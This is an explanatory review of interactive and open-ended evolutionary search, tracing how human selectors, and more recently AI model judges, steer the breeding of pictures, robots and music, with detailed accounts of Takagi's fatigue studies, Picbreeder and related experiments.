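# Replacing human selectors with AI judges in open-ended search

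## How a selector steers an evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that imitate breeding. A program produces a batch of candidates, such as pictures, robot controllers, antenna designs or pieces of code. A selector determines which few survive, and the program fills the next batch with altered copies of them. In engineering, the selector is usually a formula called the fitness function, which returns a number for each candidate. In interactive evolution, it is a person who looks at the candidates and picks. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used a model judge, a trained AI model that either makes the choice itself or supplies the scores used to make it. Many of these judges are vision-language models, which take images and text together as input.

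### Once round the loop

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the best-known early example of interactive evolution, a program called Blind Watchmaker, in 1986. He wanted to show how small steps, each kept or thrown away, add up to large changes of form. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he describes a screen with a parent figure in the middle and its fourteen offspring around it. The user clicks on one, which glides to the centre and has fourteen offspring of its own.

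Each figure, or biomorph, is drawn from a list of nine whole numbers, its genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) describes the rule that turns the list into a drawing. Eight genes set the directions and relative lengths of eight lines, three of which mirror three others, which makes the figure symmetrical. The ninth sets how often the drawing forks. The program draws a vertical line, then two more from its tip, then two from each of those tips, and so on. With the ninth gene at 4, it draws 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 lines. A mutation raises or lowers one gene by one, so any parent has eighteen possible mutations. Dawkins bred shapes that looked like insects and flowers by repeating such steps.

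Five years later, Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, let the recipe itself grow. Each candidate was a formula, written in the programming language Lisp, that took a pixel's coordinates and returned a colour. A mutation could turn X into X times 0.3, swap one function for another, or copy a piece of the formula into a different place. Sims also used crossover, which makes a child from two parents by replacing a random piece of one formula with a random piece of the other. In his example, two short parents can produce 61 different children this way. Users chose one or two pictures at a time from grids of 20 to 40, and interesting images often took 10 to 40 generations.

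In both programs, mutation and crossover change only the recipe, and the selector sees only the picture. *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) describes this as a split in what people ordinarily mean by artistic creation. The computer makes random changes, and the artist only chooses among them.

Even a selector with excellent taste can choose only from the options the program presents. Martin and colleagues worked through all of the roughly 46 million gene lists in a restricted range. Their main finding was that random mutation produces some biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that the frequent ones are simple. In their simulated populations, a common and fairly good shape could take over before a rarer, better one became established. Sims's program limited the options further by discarding formulas that were slow to compute before the user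 saw them.

### Why a person did the choosing

Sims said he put a user in the loop because it is hard to measure the visual success of an image automatically. Woolley and Stanley (2013) argue more generally, in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, that a person can act on a hunch about what is promising without having to spell out what counts as good.

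Relying on a human selector slowed the search. The genetic algorithms of the time, which scored candidates by formula, worked with populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, and no one will look through that many pictures every generation. Sims also thought small populations were tolerable because, if success depends on opinion, there is no single best picture to miss and many different results are worth having.

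He also suggested a solution, which was to record all the choices that users made over many runs and try to build a system that generalised from them to what makes an image succeed. He called this a difficult challenge. Model judges are a later answer to it, though they mostly rely on training on very large collections of human text and images rather than on records of users' choices. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that such training gives models a grasp of what people find interesting. How well models grasp this is an empirical question.

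### Search with and without a target

Sims noticed that some of his users had a goal in mind and picked whatever came closest to it, while others had no goal and followed the more interesting samples as they appeared.

Evolutionary searches in computing normally select for progress toward a goal, which has a well-known weakness. Woolley and Stanley illustrate it with simulated robots in a maze, where the fitness function rewards robots for finishing nearer the exit. Some dead ends come close to the exit, and the true route begins by leading away from it. Robots that set off along the true route therefore score badly and die out, and the search settles in a dead end. This problem is called deception. One remedy is novelty search, which drops the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere unusual, measured as the average distance between its final position and those of its nearest neighbours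 among the other robots. Novelty search worked better than rewarding progress in the deceptive mazes. But Woolley and Stanley add that it works poorly in very large spaces, because most of what is new there interests no one.

Open-ended search is search of the second kind, meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things with no fixed target at which it stops. Definitions differ in how they handle "worthwhile". In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) a process is open-ended for an observer if, at any moment, something new to that observer is still to come. A screen of random static might pass that test. Hughes and his co-authors therefore ask for two things. Suppose an observer has seen the first t results and tries to predict result number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of the error, and E for its average over chance. The sequence is novel if,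 for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that an observer who stops learning always meets something harder to predict further on. It is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that having seen more of the history always helps. Plain static fails on novelty once the observer has learned its statistics. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails on learnability, because the old channels give no clue to the next. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts much the same pair of conditions, and places language models with added memory part of the way between static models and fully open-ended agents.

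In their definition of open-endedness, Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose the error measure, which amounts to letting each observer decide what is interesting. They also require the observer to stay outside the system, whereas a selector is inside it. A search under a model judge could therefore remain open-ended for an observer like the model but stop being open-ended for a person, and both verdicts would be correct under the definition.

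An open-ended search needs an archive, a stored collection of earlier results from which new search can start. Sims kept libraries of formulas, each only a few lines long, and could mate or mutate them later. He lists one picture in his article as "extinct" and gives no formula for it in the appendix, because he made it before he wrote the program for saving genomes.

Branching means starting a new line of search from a result already in the archive. Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures from one another's results, was based on this principle. The original picture stayed in the archive, so several users could breed from it in different directions without knowing each other.

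A stepping stone is a result that leads to a later discovery nobody was aiming for when the result was kept. In the maze, a robot that wanders away from the exit is a stepping stone to one that gets out. No selector can see this kind of value when choosing, so the candidate has to survive for some other reason, such as looking odd or appealing to one person out of many.

Much of the work on open-ended search uses pictures from compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. Stanley proposed these in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006) as a shortcut that avoids simulating biological growth. A CPPN is a small neural network that draws an image by computing each point's colour from its coordinates. Its units apply functions such as a bell curve, which gives left-right symmetry, or a sine wave, which gives repetition. Feeding one into the other gives repeated parts arranged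 symmetrically. Evolution starts with very small networks and adds units over the generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that take a point's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and return hue, saturation and brightness. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the vast majority of CPPN images as uninterpretable blobs, so finding good pictures depends almost entirely on the selector.

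Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of the best overall. The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. The features define a grid of niches, with one cell for tall and heavy robots, another for tall and light ones, and so on. The program places some random robots in the grid, then repeatedly takes a robot from a random cell, mutates it, measures the offspring, and finds the cell where the offspring belongs. If that cell is empty, the offspring goes in. Otherwise, the faster of the two robots stays. A fast light robot therefore can't replace a slow heavy one, but the method protects only the differences that someone chose as features. It also needs a great many evaluations,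 as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. That is too many for a person to do by hand, which makes an AI judge, which doesn't tire, attractive.

### Direction, pressure and range

A selector's preferences set the direction of an evolutionary search. The selection pressure depends on how often and how consistently the selector chooses, and the range of forms that survive depends on how much its choices vary.

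A bias too weak to notice in any single decision can dominate a long search. If a selector repeatedly chooses between a slightly rounder shape and a slightly more angular one, and takes the rounder with probability p, then after n choices the line has moved n(2p − 1) steps towards roundness on average. A person with a strong preference for round shapes (p = 0.9) who makes 100 choices moves it 80 steps, while an AI judge with a slight preference (p = 0.6) that makes 10,000 choices moves it 2,000.

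Replacing the person with a model changes all three at once. The direction now comes from training data and written instructions. The pressure can increase enormously, because a model does not get bored. The range probably shrinks, because a thousand copies of one model are much more alike than a thousand people, though experimenters can counter this. Earle and colleagues gave their vision-language models different personalities and mixed random choices with deliberate ones. If a search is duller under a model judge than under people, there are therefore at least three possible causes. The question is whether a search under a model judge still produces things that people find new and worthwhile and, when it does not, which of the changes is responsible.

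### Exploitation, collapse and drift

Exploitation happens when a search finds candidates that score well because of the judge's errors, rather than because they have the quality the judge is meant to detect. For example, if a teacher with a large pile of essays starts treating length as a sign of effort, pupils who notice can get higher marks by writing longer essays without improving the thinking in them. In an evolutionary search, exploitation can happen without anyone noticing the error. Mutation produces a padded candidate by chance, the judge mistakenly selects it, and the next batch contains more like it.

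Diversity collapse is the narrowing of a search to many variants of a few forms, and it can happen even when the judge never makes a mistake. For example, if a radio station chose each week's songs by what its listeners requested most the week before, after a year it would be playing thirty songs that sound alike, even though the songs are good and the listeners like them. The problem is much older than model judges. Mouret and Clune remark that search algorithms tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions, even with techniques meant to keep the solutions varied.

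Value drift is a change, during a search, in the standard the selector applies, whether or not the people who set up the search would endorse the change. For example, a cook who tastes the soup every day gets used to the salt and adds a little more each week, until the soup is one the same cook would have sent back months earlier. Woolley and Stanley expect a person's criteria to shift during a run and count this as a strength, because it lets the user drop one idea and pursue a better one that has just appeared.

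Exploitation, collapse and drift call for different checks because exploitation concerns a judge's errors, collapse concerns the variety of the results, and drift concerns the judge's standard. Researchers can detect exploitation by having an independent person look at the highest-scoring candidates. They can detect collapse by measuring how different the results are from each other, without judging their quality. They can detect drift by giving the selector the same candidates early and late in the run and comparing its choices. A run that passes one check may still fail another. When Earle and colleagues increased the number of simulated personalities among their selectors, the archive's measured variety rose, but so did the number of nondescript, noisy pictures in it, some of which may have survived by exploiting the models' errors.

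## What a single human selector can and cannot do

Much of what researchers know about human selectors comes from engineers who wanted to put human taste to practical use. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers in which people evolved pictures, melodies, car bodies, suspension bridges, hearing-aid settings and robot movements. In Takagi's account, the user has a target in mind, often a vague one, and scores each candidate by how far it is from that target. For some of these tasks, only the user can judge the results, since nobody else can hear what a hearing aid sounds like to its wearer. But human judges get tired, which Takagi called the biggest remaining problem in the field.

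### Ten to twenty generations

According to Takagi, user fatigue usually limits a run to 10 or 20 generations at most. The population also has to be small, because users can compare only as many pictures as fit on the screen, or as many sounds or films as they can remember after playing them one by one. A user who scores 20 candidates in each of 20 generations makes 400 judgements. A computer can easily run 1,000 or 10,000 generations, as Takagi (1996) remarks in *System Optimization Without Numerical Target*.

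People who can stop whenever they like stop at about the same point. Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011), in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, put an image-breeding program online and in a Melbourne gallery. In each generation, the user clicked on one of sixteen pictures. The 96 people whose answers the researchers analysed stopped after a median of 9.5 generations and a mean of 12.95. The typical visitor may well have stopped sooner, because about 40% of those who started never completed the survey, and the researchers left out some who had bred fewer than three generations. People who went on longer were no happier with their pictures, as the correlation between run length and ratings was below 0.1 on every scale. So it is hard to tell whether people stopped because they were tired or because they had what they wanted.

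For some purposes, 20 generations are enough. A user can't tell very similar candidates apart, so the search only has to reach the right region, and evolutionary search tends to progress fastest early. Takagi's survey includes an experiment in which children bred interesting movements for Lego robots in five to seven generations, with a population of only nine robots. Takagi's 1996 paper describes a test of whether one person's choices are useful to others. Three people each bred a filter to clean up distorted speech, judging only by ear. Then 32 other listeners compared the distorted speech with the output of each person's filter from generations 10, 20 and 40. They preferred all nine filtered versions to the distorted speech, and each difference was significant at the 1% level.

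Selection is most useful to people who can recognise a good result but don't know how to make one. Takagi reports an experiment in which people lit a computer-generated figure to create a particular impression, either by setting the lamps themselves or by breeding the settings. Breeding helped people with little or no experience of lighting. It made no significant difference to experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and set the lamps accordingly.

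Most of these tasks had a fairly near target. One person working alone cannot reach a discovery several hundred generations away, however good their judgment is.

### Coarse scores

Precise scoring is tiring. Takagi gives the example of deciding whether a sound deserves 67 points or 68. His remedy was to let people use five levels, which they can tell apart without much thought.

Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, compared a 196-step rating slider with a 5-step one. They had 18 people use a program that breeds cartoon faces to try to reach a face they had in mind. After three generations with one version of the slider, users rated how easy it had been to score the faces. When the faces appeared one at a time, users found the five-step slider easier (significant at the 1% level). Three generations are too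 few to show how tired users would have been after twenty.

In a second experiment, ten people gave rough scores first. The program then sorted the faces by score and switched to a fine slider, which people could use to adjust their scores. They found this easier still, and the difference was again significant at the 1% level. Fine distinctions seem easier to make once the faces are in rough order.

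Coarse scoring introduces rounding error. If five equal levels cover a 100-point scale, each level is 20 points wide and a score can be up to 10 points off. If errors are spread evenly over that range, the typical error (the standard deviation) is 20/√12, or about 5.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for a scale of 100 levels. Coarse scores also produce ties for first place, which are a problem for programs that carry the best candidate over unchanged into the next generation.

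Takagi and colleagues simulated searches with continuous scores and with scores rounded to between 3 and 15 levels, running each ten times. Over the first 20 generations, the progress curves correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher. This is a weak test, because any two steadily falling curves will correlate, but the researchers also saw little difference between the curves themselves. Rounding harms the search later, after tens or hundreds of generations. A person gives up before then, but an AI judge doesn't tire and would continue long enough for rounding to matter.

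### Scores that waver

People also give the same candidate different scores on different occasions. To measure this variation, Takagi and colleagues took 20 faces from each of three generations and had one person rate each face five times, in shuffled order. They then added random errors of the measured size to their simulated scores. Coarse scoring still made no practical difference within 20 generations. Takagi's survey cites simulations of this kind to support the claim that evolutionary search works well despite human inconsistency.

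One person's scores for cartoon faces are weak evidence for such a general claim. There is good reason to expect some tolerance of inconsistency, though, because random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. How far they cancel depends on the number of choices. If a selector picks the rounder of two shapes with probability p, the line's movement after n choices has a standard deviation of 2√(np(1 − p)). With a strong preference (p = 0.9) and 20 choices, the line moves 16 steps towards roundness, give or take 2.7, so the preference is clear. With a slight preference (p = 0.6), it moves 4 steps, give or take 4.4, and could easily end up more angular than it began. After 10,000 choices, the same slight preference moves it 2,000 steps, give or take 98. Inconsistency therefore hides a person's weaker preferences in a short run, but it won't hide those of a model judge that makes thousands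 of choices.

How much inconsistency a search can tolerate from its user also depends on the search method. *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 students guided the evolution of a set of curves. The program used differential evolution, which uses the differences between existing candidates to set how much the next ones change. Consistent choices make the candidates more alike, so the changes shrink. If the user chooses inconsistently, the candidates stay different, the changes are as large in the last generation as in the first, and the search may never settle.

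### Scores that depend on the company

Users score each picture relative to the others in its batch. A picture that gets 5 out of 5 in the second generation might get only 2 in the twelfth, when the others have improved. This doesn't harm selection, which only compares candidates within a generation, but it makes the full record of scores misleading as data for learning the user's taste.

Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, tried two ways to handle shifts in a user's scoring scale. The first was to carry a few candidates into the next generation and have the user score them again. Suppose two pictures got 5 and 4 last time and now get 3 and 2. The user's scale has shifted by two points, so the program adds 2 to every score in the new generation and records a new picture's 5 as a 7. The second was to discard old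 scores and train the predictor on recent ones.

The experiment used a program to simulate the user. The task was to find the minimum of a standard mathematical test function. The program calculated the function's value for each candidate, then rounded the values within each generation to five levels. Wang and Takagi used two such functions, a population of 20 and 20 generations, with a neural network as the predictor. The search with corrected scores approached the minimum faster than a search with uncorrected scores or with no predictor, especially in the first six generations. Predictors that learned from recent scores also beat those that learned from all past scores, but by less when the scores were corrected. Wang and Takagi presented the results as curves, with no statistical test, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

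Wang and Takagi's simulated user had constant taste, because the test function stayed the same throughout. Old scores were still a poor guide, at least partly because the scale was reset in each generation, so the result doesn't show that people's tastes change. Wang and Takagi expected a real user's changes of aim to make old scores even less reliable, but they did not test this.

The same problem affects any attempt to detect value drift from scores. If a user gives a picture a 5 early in a run and a 2 later, the user's standard may not have changed. Showing the user the same two pictures at both times and asking which is better avoids the problem, because the user then judges each picture against the same alternative.

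### Changes of mind

Real users change their aims. Ray (1997), in *Aesthetic Selection*, describes the criteria of people using Sims's program as whimsical and changing in every generation as new choices appear. Takagi describes people searching a picture collection who, when the results don't match what they had in mind, can either start again or change what they are looking for. He also thinks that the candidates give people ideas, and mentions a program that helps children invent stories by breeding sequences of four pictures. These are observations by people who built or studied such programs, and they don't include how often users changed their aims. Whether such a change helps or harms depends on the search.

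Takagi reports an experiment in which people judged different ways of processing speech. When they heard the same recording throughout, they could compare candidates easily but became bored and tired. When each candidate came with a recording picked at random from 20, comparison was harder. Using one recording for all candidates in a generation and a different one in the next worked significantly better than the other arrangements.

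A bored user might start picking whatever is new, good or not. Kowaliw and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they chose one of the sixteen pictures in each generation differently for three groups of users. The first group got a new picture generated at random. The second got the candidate that differed most from the pictures in the program's memory, measured by the spread of hues, the spread of saturation and the variety of brightness. The third got a candidate whose offspring fell in a region where the program had no earlier pictures.

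Users showed some appetite for change. They picked the random newcomers noticeably often, and picked slightly altered copies of their previous choice less often than the number on screen would suggest. But they seldom picked the candidates that the program had chosen for being different. On a scale from 1 (novel) to 5 (repetitive), people who got those candidates rated the suggested pictures 3.43 on average, while the third group rated theirs 2.42. Pictures that were further apart by the program's measure therefore struck people as more repetitive. The researchers think this happened because the measure kept pushing the search away from the direction the user had chosen. In this experiment at least, people wanted new pictures that followed from what they already liked.

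It is hard to show that each person leaves a recognisable signature on the results. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, had nine students breed soft-bodied virtual creatures, each following a single word. Three students chose the more adorable creature of each pair, three the weirder and three the more solemn. Of the three who bred for adorableness, one looked for an appearance of joy, one for shapes like an animal's face, and one for movements like those of a small animal. Their creatures differed too, but each student had started from a different random population, so the differences may be due as much to the starting population as to the student. The creatures bred for solemnity all came out dense, nearly square and almost motionless, despite their different starting populations. In that case the word had a clearer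 effect than the individual did. A proper test for a personal signature would have several people start from the same population, and each person repeat the task from several others.

### Making the work lighter

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the user's workload while keeping the user in charge. Some of these require fewer judgements, but users often reported that their fatigue had not fallen in proportion.

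The best-supported remedies are small changes to the interface, such as the five-level slider. Takagi reports that with sounds, it also helped to mark the best candidate so far and let users replay it at any time, so they didn't have to remember it. In another test, people did better when the program played the next sound automatically than when they chose what to hear using 20 buttons.

In paired comparison, the selector chooses between two candidates instead of scoring each one. Takagi considers this less tiring than scoring, and a knockout tournament among n candidates takes only n − 1 comparisons. However, only the winner's place in such a tournament is reliable, because the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round and be eliminated.

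Paired comparison did not remove the burden on Miyazaki and colleagues' nine students. Each student made 600 choices, 30 in each of 20 generations, and had to enter a description of what decided each one, which must have added to the work. In a questionnaire, they tended to report more fatigue and less concentration afterwards, and most felt burdened by the repeated choices, although they generally found the task interesting. They also tended to feel that later creatures fitted the word better, though they hadn't been told that the program was evolving them. No group gave scores instead, so the study can't show whether comparing pairs is easier than scoring.

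Another approach is to breed a large population, predict how the user would score each candidate, and show only the likely favourites. One program that Takagi describes predicted scores for 200 candidates and displayed the best ten. This leaves the final choice to the person, unlike networks trained to replace the user. The approach depends on good predictions, and an attempt to use it to screen out unmusical melodies proved very difficult. A related method arranged the candidates on screen in order of predicted score, so that users only had to compare neighbours. The predictions were good in simulation, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue.

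Speeding up the search had similarly limited success. One method estimated where the best candidate lay by fitting a simple curve to the scores so far. It made searches faster on seven test functions, but did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces, the only task on which it was tried with people. It may do better on other tasks. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues had the user pick one favourite from a small subset of a large population, and only once every few generations. This cut the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard interactive search. They tested it on Onemax, where the aim is to turn a string of zeros and ones into all ones. Onemax is a good test for counting evaluations, but a poor guide to how tired a person would be after judging pictures.

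Other remedies give the user more to do. In a program for composing a suspect's face, a witness could lock features they liked, such as the eyes, so that later generations kept them. Takagi reports that each step took 30% longer, but the whole search finished sooner and produced faces significantly closer to the target. Boschetti and Takagi's *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion* describes a program that searched for the positions and shapes of buried rocks that would explain a set of gravity measurements. It drew all its candidates as points on a flat map with their scores. The user pointed to a promising spot, and the program tried a candidate from there. In all eight runs, this search ended with a better fit than the same search without a person (p < 0.01). But a formula scored the candidates, and the researchers did not measure fatigue. Takagi's argument that taking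 an active part motivates people and so tires them less is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

*Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of direct editing, which used a released program that evolves simple two-dimensional cars. A formula scores each car by how far it travels. Users can also choose which cars should breed, or change a car's genes with sliders. In half of the 808 recorded sessions, the user only watched. In another 36%, the user worked with the editor but not with the program's collections of suggested designs. The sessions with editing lasted an average of 12 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for those where the user only watched. The best car improved by an average of 243% with editing and 124% with watching alone.

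Editing may not explain all of the improvement, because keen users probably edited more and stayed longer, and a longer session gives the program more generations to improve the cars by itself. Walton and colleagues also did not measure fatigue. Editing also requires genes that a person can understand. A car has a slider for the size of each wheel, but the connections in a newly bred CPPN are unlabeled, so a user who wants a rounder shape usually has to wait for one to appear.

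## What many human selectors found together

Picbreeder's users could start from pictures that other people had already bred, so a line of pictures could pass the limit of 10 to 20 generations and run for more than a hundred, while each person added about a dozen. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder* how the site worked and what its users did in the three years after it opened in August 2007. Earle and colleagues later repeated the experiment with vision-language models in place of the users.

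### From one breeder to the next

Visitors usually began by browsing. The front page showed the best-rated pictures of all time, the pictures users had branched from most often, some well-rated new ones, and eight random ones that changed with each page load. Visitors could also search by tags such as "face" or "fish", or look up a picture's parent and children.

To branch, the user pressed a button next to a picture, which loaded a copy of its CPPN into the breeding program. The program showed 15 pictures, and the user selected one to 14 of them as parents and pressed another button to get the next 15. A slider set how large the mutations were, and a user who disliked the whole batch could ask for a new one or go back a generation. Users could also start from a random population, but few published pictures began that way.

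Users published and tagged the pictures they were happy with. The site linked each picture to its parent and displayed the average rating from other users underneath.

Branching saved work because the new user inherited a network that Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), had already built up. In one example from Secretan and colleagues, breeding a landscape from a random start took 40 generations. A second landscape, branched from the first, took 14 because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

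Earlier group projects had mostly pooled their users' votes. The Living Image Project, which also bred CPPN pictures online, needed 300 votes for each generation. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. Its users had no way to coordinate, so their votes could work against each other. Picbreeder's users didn't need to agree, because they could evolve pictures on separate branches.

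### Depth without fatigue

By August 2010, the site held over 7,500 published pictures from more than 500 registered users and some anonymous ones. The researchers had made 827 of the pictures. About 88% of all the pictures were branches from earlier ones.

The median published picture came from a session of 11 generations, so people stopped about as soon as they did in Kowaliw and colleagues' gallery. But it had 135 generations behind it in total, spread over seven earlier published pictures. Secretan and colleagues report that 98% of the 763 pictures in the site's top-rated category had taken more than the 20 generations that a lone user can manage. Nearly every other picture on the site had too, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that more generations led to better pictures. The top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 for all pictures. Among pictures with at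 least one rating, the correlation between generations and average rating was only 0.088.

Picbreeder's long lines of descent mattered because people were choosing along the way. CPPNs evolved for similar numbers of generations with a random choice at each step produced images that had some structure but didn't resemble anything, while Picbreeder's users had bred recognisable faces, animals, planets and landscapes.

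Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that interactive evolution still can't match expert artists, and that older programs with ready-made effects such as blurs and fractals had produced pictures at least as attractive as Picbreeder's. Picbreeder stood out because so many of its pictures looked like recognizable things.

### An alien face becomes a car

In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes breeding a picture of a car from another user's picture of an alien's face. He had wanted more alien faces, but over the next generations the eyes moved down and turned into wheels. If he had wanted a car from the start, he would not have picked the alien, because it looked nothing like one. He also says he would not have bred the alien himself, so the car depended on somebody else's taste.

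The Skull, one of the site's best-known pictures, has a similar history. Its ancestors over 74 generations included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Stanley gives further examples, including a teapot, a penguin and a lamp, and concludes that stepping stones almost never resemble the final product. He also makes the stronger claim that people can find such things only by not looking for them.

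The story of the car supports a slightly narrower conclusion. Stanley did have an aim, which was to get more aliens, and he dropped it when something better turned up. The car could emerge only because the alien had survived for reasons unrelated to cars and the person breeding from it was free to change his mind. Also, all his examples are successes traced backwards. To support the stronger conclusion, he would need to report how often users set out to breed a particular thing and succeeded, which he doesn't.

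### Finds turned into targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six Picbreeder pictures again, this time setting each one as a target. They used the same software but replaced the users with a formula that rewarded candidates for resembling the target. The population was 150 instead of 15, and each run could last up to 30,000 generations. They did 20 runs for each target.

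The formula compared the brightness of the two pictures at each of 128 × 128 points, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. For each of these features, with value c in the candidate and t in the target, the error was

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|),

which is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 for a bad one. A candidate's fitness was 1 minus the square of its average error, and a run succeeded if it reached 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average difference of 5.75%, but that figure leaves out the squaring. With the squaring, the pass mark allowed an average difference of about 14%, so the test was more lenient than they describe.

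| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

Each failed run examined 150 × 30,000 = 4.5 million candidates. Picbreeder's users together had gone through a little over 140,000 generations of 15 pictures each, or about 2.1 million pictures in total, and found thousands worth publishing.

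The formula worked on an easier problem. When the researchers supplied the correct wiring for the simplest target and left only the connection weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to deception, meaning that the pictures leading to a target may not resemble it. A single user evolved the Eye in 12 generations, and for about the first seven the pictures looked nothing like an eye. A formula that rewards resemblance discards those pictures, and a more accurate formula would discard them more reliably.

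This is good evidence that resemblance to the goal is a poor guide to stepping stones. But the experiment had no automated runs without a target, so it can't separate the harm done by the target from the benefit of having people choose. It also doesn't show that people would have done better at the same task. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person.

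The choice of targets also matters, because the researchers picked these pictures after users had found them, and any particular picture is an unlikely result when so many are possible. Woolley and Stanley accept that the Skull might never appear again. They think the result to explain is that Picbreeder kept producing interesting pictures of one kind or another, and that a search should be judged by whether it does that. This standard is reasonable for open-ended search, but it makes the verdict depend on who decides what is interesting.

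Woolley and Stanley later tested human hunches more directly in work on robot mazes. A person picked promising robots and could ask for novel offspring from them. They report that this combination solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. By then, they called the interpretation of the Picbreeder result controversial. Mazes are much smaller search spaces than pictures, but the maze work did compare searches with and without a person's choices.

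### Tidy and untidy networks

Even the successful copies were badly built, with between one and a half and nearly five times as many network connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the formula rewards any small patch that makes the picture slightly more like the target, and each patch adds structure.

Kumar and colleagues examined this kind of difference in detail in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They rewrote the Skull's network as a conventional layered network that computes exactly the same picture. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, using gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. They trained it until it gave the right colour at every point, so the two skulls look the same to the eye.

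A CPPN's internal units can be drawn as pictures too, by plotting each unit's output at every point. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units represent the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final layer. When the researchers changed one weight at a time in the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. Such changes only distorted the picture in the trained network. The researchers selected the examples to show both networks at their best, and published the full set. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for the Picbreeder butterfly and its trained copy.

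The tidy kind of structure is called a unified factored representation because each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. The untidy kind is called a fractured entangled representation.

Human choice may not fully explain why the Picbreeder networks are tidier. The two skulls differ in method as well as in whether there was a target, since NEAT grows a network from almost nothing and gradient descent adjusts one of fixed size. But Kumar and colleagues expect evolution toward a fixed target to produce untidy networks too. Woolley and Stanley's oversized copies give this some support, although the number of connections is a crude measure of how well organised a network is. The Skull and the butterfly are among the site's most admired pictures and may also be tidier than most, but Kumar and colleagues cite a systematic study by Huizinga and colleagues that found such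 structure to be common on Picbreeder.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) suggest that choosing pictures could tidy up the networks behind them because Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes produce varied pictures that people find compelling. If a skull's offspring are mostly other plausible faces, a user has more to choose from and the line is more likely to continue, whereas it probably ends if they are mostly smears. On this account, people unintentionally selected for good descendants as well as good pictures.

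Lehman and Stanley also tested whether the structure is useful. They repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of the picture and then back to the original, and checked whether the rest of the picture had changed. The Picbreeder networks preserved the rest substantially better than the copies trained by gradient descent. However, the researchers used variations that suited the Picbreeder networks' structure, and they don't expect the advantage to hold for variations that conflict with it.

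### Music by public vote

In DarwinTunes, a project by Robert MacCallum, Armand Leroi and colleagues at Imperial College London, thousands of listeners all rated the same population of music and had no archive to branch from.

The population was 100 eight-second loops of sound. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that every loop had a fixed format of four bars of four beats in the Western 12-tone scale. The loops used artificial tones because some listeners might dislike a particular instrument, such as the accordion. The researchers first let the loops mate and mutate at random for 100 generations to create variety. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), listeners then scored loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". Once 20 loops had scores, the program paired up the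 top ten and mixed their parts to make 20 new loops, which replaced all 20 scored loops, including the parents.

The paper covers 2,513 generations. New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* reports totals of 6,931 listeners, 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops. Listeners gave about 12 ratings each on average, so nobody needed to get tired, but loops received fewer than two each, so selection in any one generation must have been noisy.

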